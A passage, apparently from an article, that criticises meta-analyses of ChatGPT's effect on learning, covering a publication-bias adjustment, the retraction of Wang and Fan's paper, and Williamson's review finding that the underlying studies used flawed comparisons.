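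Even the lower figure is uncertain. Its 95% credible interval runs from 0.000 to 0.323, and the adjustment relies on assumptions about unpublished studies. Results also varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a large harm to a large benefit. A separate re-analysis of Wang and Fan's data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, found no evidence of a benefit after a similar adjustment.

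The problem extends well beyond the paper that Springer Nature retracted. Williamson reviews the wider evidence in the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. He describes a preprint in which Patrick O'Neill examined a sample of meta-analyses on AI in education and concluded that none had a valid basis for its claims. Lawson and colleagues checked the studies behind two meta-analyses, including Wang and Fan's, and found that most had not fairly compared students with and without ChatGPT. Classes that used the chatbot were often also taught differently from those that did not. Williamson says publishers continue to issue meta-analyses with similar faults, and a list of retractions would include only one of them.
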